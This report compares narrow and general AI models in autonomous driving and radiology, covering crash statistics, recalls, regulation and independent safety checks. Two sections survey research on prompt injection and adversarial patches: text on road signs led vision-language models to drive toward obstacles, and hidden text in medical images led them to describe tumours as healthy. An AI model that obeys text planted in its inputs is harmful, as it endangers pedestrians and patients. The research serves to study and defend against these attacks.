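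These lists leave out anything the engineers did not plan for. In 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using as a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The perception system kept relabeling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, which removed an independent safety layer.

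In an end-to-end system, developers train all the stages together. If the planned path is bad, training adjusts every layer, including the ones that process the images. The layers exchange long strings of numbers, called embeddings, which can carry details that nobody thought to list, such as a pedestrian's hesitant posture. But people can't read embeddings, so it is much harder to find out why the system chose a bad path.

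The newest systems add a language model for its general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A planner that checks only for free space would drive past the fire, but a language model can suggest another route.

### How Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia build their systems

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has moved from many specialized models to a few large ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the old arrangement as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain as the service grew.

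Its replacement has two parts, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to react quickly. The other, a language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes but is too slow to control the car directly. Waymo trains the system end to end, but the system also outputs readable objects and road layouts, and the cars carry detailed maps.

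A separate validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it uses AI, and the model that proposes the paths also produces signals for checking them. The layer is therefore less independent than the single-pulse circuit on the repaired Therac-25, which measured the radiation directly.

Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end system, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer would have to decide, for example, how far a car may cross the center line to avoid a deep puddle. The British company Wayve trained a single model for the whole driving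 task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. In most Teslas the human driver is the independent check on the software. Outsiders cannot easily establish what other checks Tesla and Wayve place between the model and the controls.

The chipmaker Nvidia publishes Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, for others to build on. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the model writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. A company that puts it in a car has to decide which safeguards to add.

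Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors add risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the largest models still hallucinate. He has a commercial reason to say so, and Waymo's own researchers have built such a model. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describe that model, EMMA, which uses Gemini to produce a future path from camera images and text. Still, Waymo has kept its extra sensors, maps and validation layer despite their cost.

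### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published.

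| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% and those that injured cyclists by 86%. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%. These made up 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, almost half, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

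The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The human average also includes old cars and drunk drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. No equivalent crash comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo is probably still safer than they are, but by less than the table suggests.

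Some Waymo cars have nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell as much as crashes that injured someone.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that every operator must file with the regulator, and the method has been peer-reviewed. The analysis is strong evidence that these cars injure far fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. It does not cover freeways or snow, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to measure fatal crashes separately.

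### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Days later the company issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand.

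In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where a language model helps. The recall shows that adding a model with broad knowledge had not solved the problem, though it does not show whether the language model misread the signals or another part of the system failed.

*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for passing stopped school buses. Waymo said all the cars had the corrected software by November 17, 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of cars involved as 2,895.

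Waymo drove many more miles in the year after the correction, which could explain part of that majority, but a correction that worked should still have left very few incidents. Waymo could update its whole fleet much faster than Fiat Chrysler repaired its Jeeps, though that doesn't help if the update leaves the problem partly unfixed.

In its recall filing, Waymo reported no collisions with school buses or children, so these incidents do not appear in the crash table. They are still serious because the rule is meant to protect children who may run out from behind the bus.

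Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA alleges no crash. It is separate from the agency's investigations of the software in Tesla's ordinary cars. A Cybercab passenger cannot press the brake, as a Camry driver could when the throttle stuck open.

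### Why the companies can't be ranked

Companies that operate driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones that would never be reported to the police. A crash count means little without the distance driven. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates because it publishes its miles for each area, but they cannot calculate comparable rates for companies that don't.

Location affects crash rates just as much. On Waymo's measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company operating only in San Francisco could report more than three times the crash rate of one operating only in Phoenix, even if their cars were equally good.

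The crash rate of a supervised system describes the car and driver together, because a crash that the driver prevents by grabbing the wheel never appears in the data. The rate therefore cannot predict how the same software would perform in a car with no driver.

Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, while government summaries often count crashes. An average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the two counts directly makes the robotaxi look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

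### From stickers to written instructions

Attacks on narrow driving models are almost ten years old. In 2017 a team from four American universities altered street signs in ways that looked harmless to people but changed how an AI model classified them (Morris, 2017, *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*). Stickers in the right places made the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Other researchers printed patterned patches that fooled object detection models.

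These attacks made a narrow model give the wrong label from its own list. Such an error could be deadly at a junction, although a car with a map of stop signs could check the model's output against the map.

An attacker can use a sign to carry out prompt injection on a model that reads language. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on DriveLM, a research method that asks a language model a series of questions about a road scene before it chooses an action. They first searched for effective wording, then adjusted the sign's colors, size and position until it worked across many images.

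This search was necessary because crude signs often failed. When someone held up the word "Proceed" in front of a crossing full of pedestrians, the model still chose to stop, but it chose to drive on when the same word was in different colors.

The team also tested printed signs on a small robot car in a laboratory, with another robot blocking its way. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the command to go because the sign suggested that it was safe. GPT-4o was much easier to manipulate with signs than InternVL, a smaller open model, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer against this attack, although GPT-4o is now old and newer models may resist it better.

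Later studies used other models and other kinds of attack:

| Study | Attack | Models | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Text on signs | GPT-4o with DriveLM | Road images | 82% (2% without a sign) |
| Burbano and colleagues | Text on signs | InternVL with DriveLM | Road images | 51% (33% without) |
| Burbano and colleagues | Text on signs | GPT-4o | Small robot car | 88% to 93% (4% without) |
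| Burbano and colleagues | Text on signs | InternVL | Small robot car | 42% to 54% (17% without) |
| Ling and colleagues | Text on objects | Ten general models | Simulators, small ground vehicle | 70% to 98% in simulation, over 80% on the vehicle |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Patterned patches | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Driving simulator | 74% to 76% of frames (4% to 6% without) |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Garbled text commands | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | Driving simulator | Up to 72% |

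The success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker does not need to know what the user has asked the model to do. But its experiments tested general navigation and answering questions about a scene, not driving.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches that contained no readable instruction. One covered a square meter of a bus shelter's advertising panel and was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. Each patch took about 6,000 queries to design. The wrong recommendations lasted for six to eight frames in a row, taken half a second apart, long enough for a car at 30 kilometers an hour to travel about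 25 meters or more. Language models are therefore vulnerable to patches, as the older detectors were, and also to readable instructions.

End-to-end planners without a language model are also vulnerable to patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, in tests on recorded driving, one planner came dangerously close in time to a collision in 22.8% of cases with a patch, up from 4.9% without one.

The Alpamayo attack is closer to an ordinary fault. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) scrambled words, changed capitalization or altered characters in the model's text commands, as a poor speech-recognition system might. In the simulator they applied one random change at each step without searching for an effective one. They counted an attack as successful when the car strayed well beyond its normal path. This does not always mean a crash, but collisions also increased.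 A simple rule-based filter on the commands removed much of the problem, which would not arise in a modular planner that accepts only "left", "right" or "straight".

Filtering the words on road signs is harder, because drivers have to obey some of them. In two examples from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", but drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defense compares the text with the rest of the scene and handled both signs correctly. Two examples are too few to show how well it would work in traffic.

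None of these attacks used a full-sized car, and none targeted the complete system of a commercial robotaxi. An attacker who fooled Waymo's language model would still have to get a dangerous path past the lidar, the maps and the validation layer. That is a good reason to doubt that success rates of 80% would carry over, though these attacks did not test it.

### Has average performance improved?

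Waymo's figures fit the prediction that a general model improves average performance. An example in its FAQ gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If the total is now about 80, there were about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million, so the rate roughly halved while Waymo was moving to fewer, larger models.

Waymo also changed its hardware and entered new cities in that time, so the improvement may have other causes. It pools results from different software versions, and no company has published crash rates for its modular and general systems on the same roads.

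### Rare failures and written explanations

Waymo's recalls show that rare situations remain difficult, but they don't show whether those situations are harder for general models than for modular ones. Modular systems also failed badly in unusual scenes, as in the Uber crash.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that in a simulator unfamiliar to Alpamayo 1.5, the model tended to get stuck on an empty suburban road, explaining that it was avoiding speed bumps and animals that were not there. Inserting an imaginary car into the model's reasoning left it 20.1 meters behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds, so an invented obstacle can change how the car drives. The simulator's artificial images may account for much of this, and nobody has shown that it happens as often on real roads.

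The explanations might warn that something is wrong. *Lost in Fog* (2026) describes tests of an earlier Alpamayo model with fog, image noise and altered lighting. When these changed the model's explanation, its path shifted 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. But Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak link between explanation and path when they garbled the commands, and the path sometimes changed a lot while the explanation barely changed. A monitor that reads explanations could catch some failures but would miss others, so it can't replace a check on the path itself.

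### One model in every car

All 4,488 Waymo cars needed the same two recalls because they run the same software. Human drivers also misunderstand police officers, but one software update can introduce the same mistake in every car.

Waymo also builds its driver, the simulator that trains it and the "critic" that looks for bad driving from the same foundation model. If that model represents a school bus's stop arm badly, the driver may pass the bus, the simulator may generate too few realistic buses, and the critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo reduces this risk by adapting each system separately and adding feedback from passengers and human experts. It has not published a measure of how often the driver and the critic miss the same problem.

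Evidence across companies is also missing. The closest is the research on Alpamayo, a widely used family of models in which separate teams keep finding weaknesses.

### A small brake on a large model

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) provide the clearest test of an independent layer in their competition entry, *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. They built a large driving model and ran it through the same 150 simulated scenes with and without a simple emergency brake. Without the brake, the car caused a collision in an average of 34 scenes. In 64% of the front collisions, the model's last plan included no braking.

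The brake uses a small, separately trained detector that finds people and vehicles in the front camera image. If the nearest one in the car's path is *d* meters away and the gap is closing at *c* meters per second, the program allows for a stopping gap and a delay, then works out how hard the car must brake:

*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*

required braking = *c*² / 2*g*

The program brakes when the required braking exceeds 3 meters per second squared, whatever the large model has planned. Suppose the car is closing on a stopped truck at 8 meters per second. At 20 meters from the truck, the required braking is 2.2 meters per second squared, so the program only prevents the car from speeding up. At 15 meters, it is 3.4, so the program brakes.

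The brake cut the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. But other vehicles ran into the back of the car in 24 scenes on average, up from 15, and the car left the road in 29, up from about 23. In some scenes, the car may have left the road only because it no longer crashed first. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

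The brake does not read text, so a sign telling the car to proceed would not stop it from working. A patch that hid a vehicle from the detector might keep it from working, and a dirty camera would affect both the model and its brake. A radar-based brake would be more independent of the model.

No simple rule could catch the cars that left the road. The team considered a guard that would act when a car strayed from its route, but cars left the road after straying a median of only 0.67 meters, about as far as cars strayed in successful runs.

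Waymo's validation layer is far more elaborate and is supposed to check paths against traffic laws. Yet cars using it illegally drove past stopped school buses. Either the rule was missing or the layer did not receive the information it needed to apply it. Waymo has not said which, and it did not report how often the layer blocks a path in either of its accounts of the layer.

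## Medical imaging: from single-task models to general models

A radiologist usually has a chance to catch imaging software's mistakes before they affect a patient, whereas a driving model's mistake can reach the brakes within a second. Companies have begun putting general models inside imaging products, but the ones that the FDA has cleared still mostly give short, fixed outputs. Software that writes whole reports is at an earlier stage. In laboratory tests, researchers have made general models overlook cancers by hiding a sentence in the image.

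### What a cleared tool does

A typical imaging tool looks for one finding on one type of scan, such as bleeding on a CT scan of the head. If its score passes a threshold, the tool moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan. The FDA calls these triage tools and puts them in Class II, its category for moderate risk.

Most of these tools reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The main evidence for a triage tool is its sensitivity, the share of scans with the condition that it flags, and its specificity, the share of scans without the condition that it does not flag. Both are easy to measure because the output is a yes or a no. If a tool flags 194 of 200 scans that show bleeding, its measured sensitivity is 97%, and its true sensitivity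 is probably between 94% and 99%.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices authorized by the end of 2025. The list is incomplete and does not separate narrow models from general ones. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA asks manufacturers to include enough detail in their public summaries that a later version can identify devices that use language models.

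### What a general model adds

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, a broken rib, a misplaced tube or an unsuspected tumor. To cover a hundred findings with single-task tools, a hospital has to buy, connect and monitor a hundred products, and each manufacturer needs labeled examples of the finding its tool detects. A base model first learns from a large collection of mostly unlabeled scans, and developers can then adapt it to each finding with far fewer labels.

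A general model that also handles language can write the report. It can compare the scan with earlier ones and consider why the doctor ordered it, since a faint shadow on the lung suggests different things in a patient with a fever and a patient who has had cancer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from the current scan, earlier scans and the reason for the order. The extra information can also mislead a model, and *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) is about this problem.

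### General models inside narrow products

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared a CT triage tool from the Israeli company Aidoc. The tool highlights scans that may show one of the conditions it covers, but does not diagnose or describe anything. The clearance added 11 conditions to three that Aidoc already covered (Aidoc, 2026). *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such clearances, found that only this tool and a second Aidoc tool cleared in February had FDA summaries that used the term "foundation model", another name for a base model.

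Innolitics counted 14 cleared devices that use or build on general-model technology, but it inferred eight from press releases, research papers or the number of conditions covered. One of the eight, a prostate cancer tool, predates its maker's base model, so 14 is a generous count. Innolitics could also have missed some, because manufacturers tend to describe new technology in familiar terms to make equivalence to existing devices easier to argue.

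Aidoc's studies for the FDA found an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98%, with fewer false positives than single-condition tools, according to Ynetnews' *FDA approves Aidoc's first-of-its-kind AI triage platform for emergency and outpatient imaging*. False positives matter more as a tool checks for more conditions. If each of 14 checks wrongly flags 2% of healthy scans, and the errors are independent, about a quarter of healthy scans would be falsely flagged at least once.

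In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a base model to find suspected abnormalities and mark where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The output is still a set of marks on an image. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, which covers a tool that flags seven urgent conditions on abdominal scans, calls this approach a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core".

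The shell removes much of the danger of open-ended output, because a triage tool cannot invent a previous scan or recommend the wrong drug. It also makes ordinary testing possible again, one condition at a time. The core can still make mistakes for reasons a test set does not reveal, and one fault in it could affect all 14 of Aidoc's conditions.

Software that drafts reports is at an earlier regulatory stage. The FDA gave its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to an Aidoc feature covering more than 100 findings on chest X-rays (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai, which makes Harrison.Rad, announced the same designation for its drafting software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

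Europe has gone furthest in removing the radiologist, though only for a narrow task. In September 2026, the breast-screening company Vara received a certificate that lets its software report normal exams in 32 countries without a radiologist reading them, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). If the software misses a cancer in one of those exams, it may not be found until the woman's next screening appointment or until she notices a lump.

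### Rules for open-ended output and supplier updates

The FDA has not decided how to evaluate devices that write free text. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on the subject. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to MedTech Dive, the paper acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

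The FDA's proposed alternative is modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks and then be confirmed clinically. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists options for the clinical step, from running the device on old cases to a full clinical study. They include shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real patients but nobody acts on its answers. The amount of evidence a company needs would depend on how directly the device influences treatment and how bad a wrong answer would be.

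The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring would catch false alarms quickly, because a radiologist sees them the same day. It would be much worse at catching missed tumors, which may not be found for a year or more, and then perhaps at another hospital.

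Supplier updates are the other unsolved problem. The FDA already lets a manufacturer describe future changes in advance and then make them without a new application. The manufacturer has to specify and validate the changes and make them exactly as planned (Ballard Spahr, 2025). But a device built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model, even if the manufacturer planned no change. Under the discussion paper, the manufacturer is responsible for evaluating the finished device. The paper includes a question about which contracts and technical controls would let the manufacturer detect an update. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which device makers could then cite.

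Device makers have reason to insist on a contract that keeps one version of the model available for years. Otherwise, they may learn that their product has changed only when a radiologist complains.

In the European Union, independent certification bodies assess most medical software before it can carry the CE mark, which allows it to be sold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI that needs this assessment as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee it. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that the maker planned and documented from the start. An unannounced change by a supplier would not qualify under either system.

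### The same scans, two kinds of model

Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) compared three general models with a small image network trained to detect wrist fractures, in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*. They used wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The trained network classified about 82% of the children correctly. The general models, which had received no special training, classified about 50% to 55% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

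GPT-4o reported a fracture in 855 of the 1,000 children, but only 427 of them had one. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its confidence as 90 out of 100 for almost every image, whether its answer was right or wrong. All three models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models perform. The narrow network also had an advantage, because its training and test images came from the same collection.

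General models have since improved fast. One rough measure is Radiology's Last Exam, a set of deliberately hard cases from CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025 radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%. By November Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of the trainee radiologists' 45%, according to the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

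The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version of the exam, which has 200 cases and also scores judgment. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone the strongest model nearly matched the radiologists, so most of the gap came from confident wrong answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

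Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general ones. The medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong. In one comparison in *Sage-Med* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat the medical model the paper introduces on most of the benchmarks. A review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), found that general models avoided inventing things in a median of 76.6% of test cases, compared with 51.3% for medical ones.

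These medical models are mostly small general models with extra medical training, not single-finding tools like the ones the FDA has cleared. The studies therefore show that size and broad training can matter more than medical specialization, but they provide little evidence on whether a leading general model would beat a good triage tool at the tool's own task. Comparisons also depend heavily on the settings. Harrison.ai's report tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), so it doesn't show how well either model can perform.

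### Scans from an unfamiliar hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients, and narrow models often perform worse when used at a new hospital. Recent evidence gives only modest support to the idea that models with broader training perform better in new hospitals.

The usual measure is AUROC, the percent chance that a model scores a random scan with a finding higher than a random scan without it. A perfect model scores 100 and random guessing scores 50. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a CT base model called Pillar-0 scored 86.1 on 3,039 scans from the collection used in development and 79.6 on 3,630 scans from another hospital. The second test covered a slightly different set of findings, so not all of the drop comes from the change of hospital.

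Models used without adjustment can do much worse. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) tested public CT models on chest scans from another center. In one comparison, all three models scored between 49 and 55 on lung nodules (small growths that can be early cancers), about what guessing would score.

Adjusting a model to local scans can raise its accuracy but introduce a worse kind of error. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026), researchers adapted general CT models to tell liver tumors apart and tested them on an outside collection of scans. At first the better classifier never mistook a malignant tumor for a hemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels. Recalibrating it with local data raised its accuracy but made it label some cancers as hemangiomas, an error that a hospital checking only accuracy would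 have missed.

None of these three studies shows that a single-finding tool loses more performance than a general model on the same outside scans, which is the comparison a hospital would need.

### Hidden text in the image

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether an inserted instruction could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients, all with obvious, confirmed tumors, and told the models to describe the organ but say it looks healthy. In some versions, the instruction appeared in the image in text so faint or tiny that a doctor would be unlikely to notice it. In others, they put it in the written prompt or the previous image. They made 594 attacks on four models.

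| Model | Tumors missed normally | Tumors missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text worked as well as plain text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. The team then asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the answer, but this failed for three of the four. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much. When the researchers told it to answer ethically, the attack's success rate fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

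An attacker could mislead a model without having access to it, because hospitals receive scans from outside clinics on discs or through servers, and a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt on its way to the model's provider. Ordinary writing on pathology slides has also misled models, so an attacker may not be necessary.

These models are now old. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a study by a partly overlapping team, tested newer ones on 100 clips of surgical video. With false text visible throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen from 74% to 22%, so Google's models became more resistant, though not resistant enough for use in an operating theater. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes output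 a warning that the text did not match the video.

When the team asked the models to assess the color, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding, the false text often changed those intermediate answers as well. A wrong explanation could therefore still seem consistent to a doctor reading it.

Two parts of a system that check each other can fail in the same way. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. One part finds the five most similar pictures in a reference collection and takes the majority diagnosis, while a language model makes its own judgment. If the two disagree, someone should look again. Text hidden in the photograph, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy", often misled both parts. When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, the two were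 wrong together in 55% of cases, and comparing their answers exposed only 29% of the cases with an error. When it searched with the full photograph, which shrank the text to under three pixels high, they were wrong together in 35% of cases, and the comparison exposed 57% of the cases with an error.

This is a common-cause failure because the parts share the same image. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so agreement between the parts is weak reassurance. The language models in this test were small, and larger ones may resist better. The picture-matching part is more worrying for products already on sale because it followed the text even though it produced a fixed output. Its image model was trained on pictures paired with captions. Whether a cleared triage tool shares this weakness depends on how its base model was trained, which manufacturers rarely disclose.

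Narrow classifiers trained only on images and labels don't follow instructions, but attackers can fool them by calculating which tiny pixel changes will push the score furthest in the wrong direction. The altered scan looks the same to a person. In 2018 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues did this to classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and cut their accuracy to almost nothing when they had full access to the model. Such an attack takes technical skill and usually either the model itself or a close copy, while hiding a written instruction in a scan for a general model takes only an image editor and one sentence.

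### One collapsed lung, two kinds of software

Suppose a hospital does 10,000 chest CT scans a year, and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. A triage tool with 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity finds 97 and misses three. It also flags 198 scans by mistake, so about a third of its flags are correct. A general model that replaces the tool reads the scan, the earlier scans and the referral note, and drafts the whole report.

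| What goes wrong | Who would notice | What is left if the radiologist relies on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool misses the collapse | The radiologist, later than is safe | The radiologist still opens the scan, perhaps expecting nothing |
| Triage tool flags a healthy lung | The radiologist, within minutes | The same, since the flag is a request to look |
| Report leaves out the collapse | A radiologist who looks at the scan before the draft | The treating doctor's suspicion and the patient's symptoms |
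| Report invents a finding | A radiologist who compares the draft with the scan | Whatever test or treatment comes next, which may do harm |
| Hidden text produces a normal report | Possibly nobody in radiology | The patient's symptoms |

A radiologist can more easily rely completely on a finished draft than on a triage tool, which produces no text to sign. This reliance does little harm when the model works normally but a lot when it fails badly. Suppose the radiologist alone misses 5% of collapsed lungs and the general model misses 3%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.15%. If the radiologist accepts half of the model's omissions, they miss 1.5%, which is still much better than the radiologist alone. But if hidden text makes the model miss 90%, a radiologist who accepts half of its omissions misses 45%, compared with 4.5% for one who reads the scan independently.

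Relying on AI may also weaken radiologists' skills. In a 2025 Polish study, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies were assessed on the examinations they did without it. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, according to The Decoder. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

A hospital can keep more protection by using single-task tools to identify findings. *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product that turns the findings of whichever AI tools a practice has chosen into a draft report. The product could still drop or distort a finding when writing the draft, but a simple program can check that everything the tools found appears in it.

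### The predictions in radiology

The evidence for the prediction about average performance is weaker here than in driving. The best general models have gone from 30% to near-expert accuracy on hard cases in under a year, but no hospital system publishes missed findings per thousand scans, whereas Waymo can count injuries over 271 million miles. Missed tumors are harder to count than crashes because they go unnoticed until somebody looks at the scan again.

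The prediction about rare failures looks sound. The FDA's paper acknowledges that it may be impossible to test open-ended devices fully. A model may, for example, report two kidneys in a patient who has one, because most people have two. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all did worse on images of unusual anatomy than on typical ones, and rewording the question in nine ways did not close the gap.

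The evidence on attacks is stronger than in driving because hidden text worked on real medical images, although researchers planted the text themselves. HOPPR offers its base model to other companies, and DeepHealth has announced a partnership to build on it, so one weakness could appear in several companies' products. There is little evidence on this risk, and nobody seems to have measured how often such products miss the same finding.

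An independent check is also much easier in radiology than in driving because there is more time for it. A car's guard must perceive the road and act within a second, but a scan does not change, so a second reader can examine it an hour later. A hospital that buys a report-writing model could keep running its old triage tools on the same scans and send every disagreement to a radiologist, provided the tools and the new model do not share a base model.
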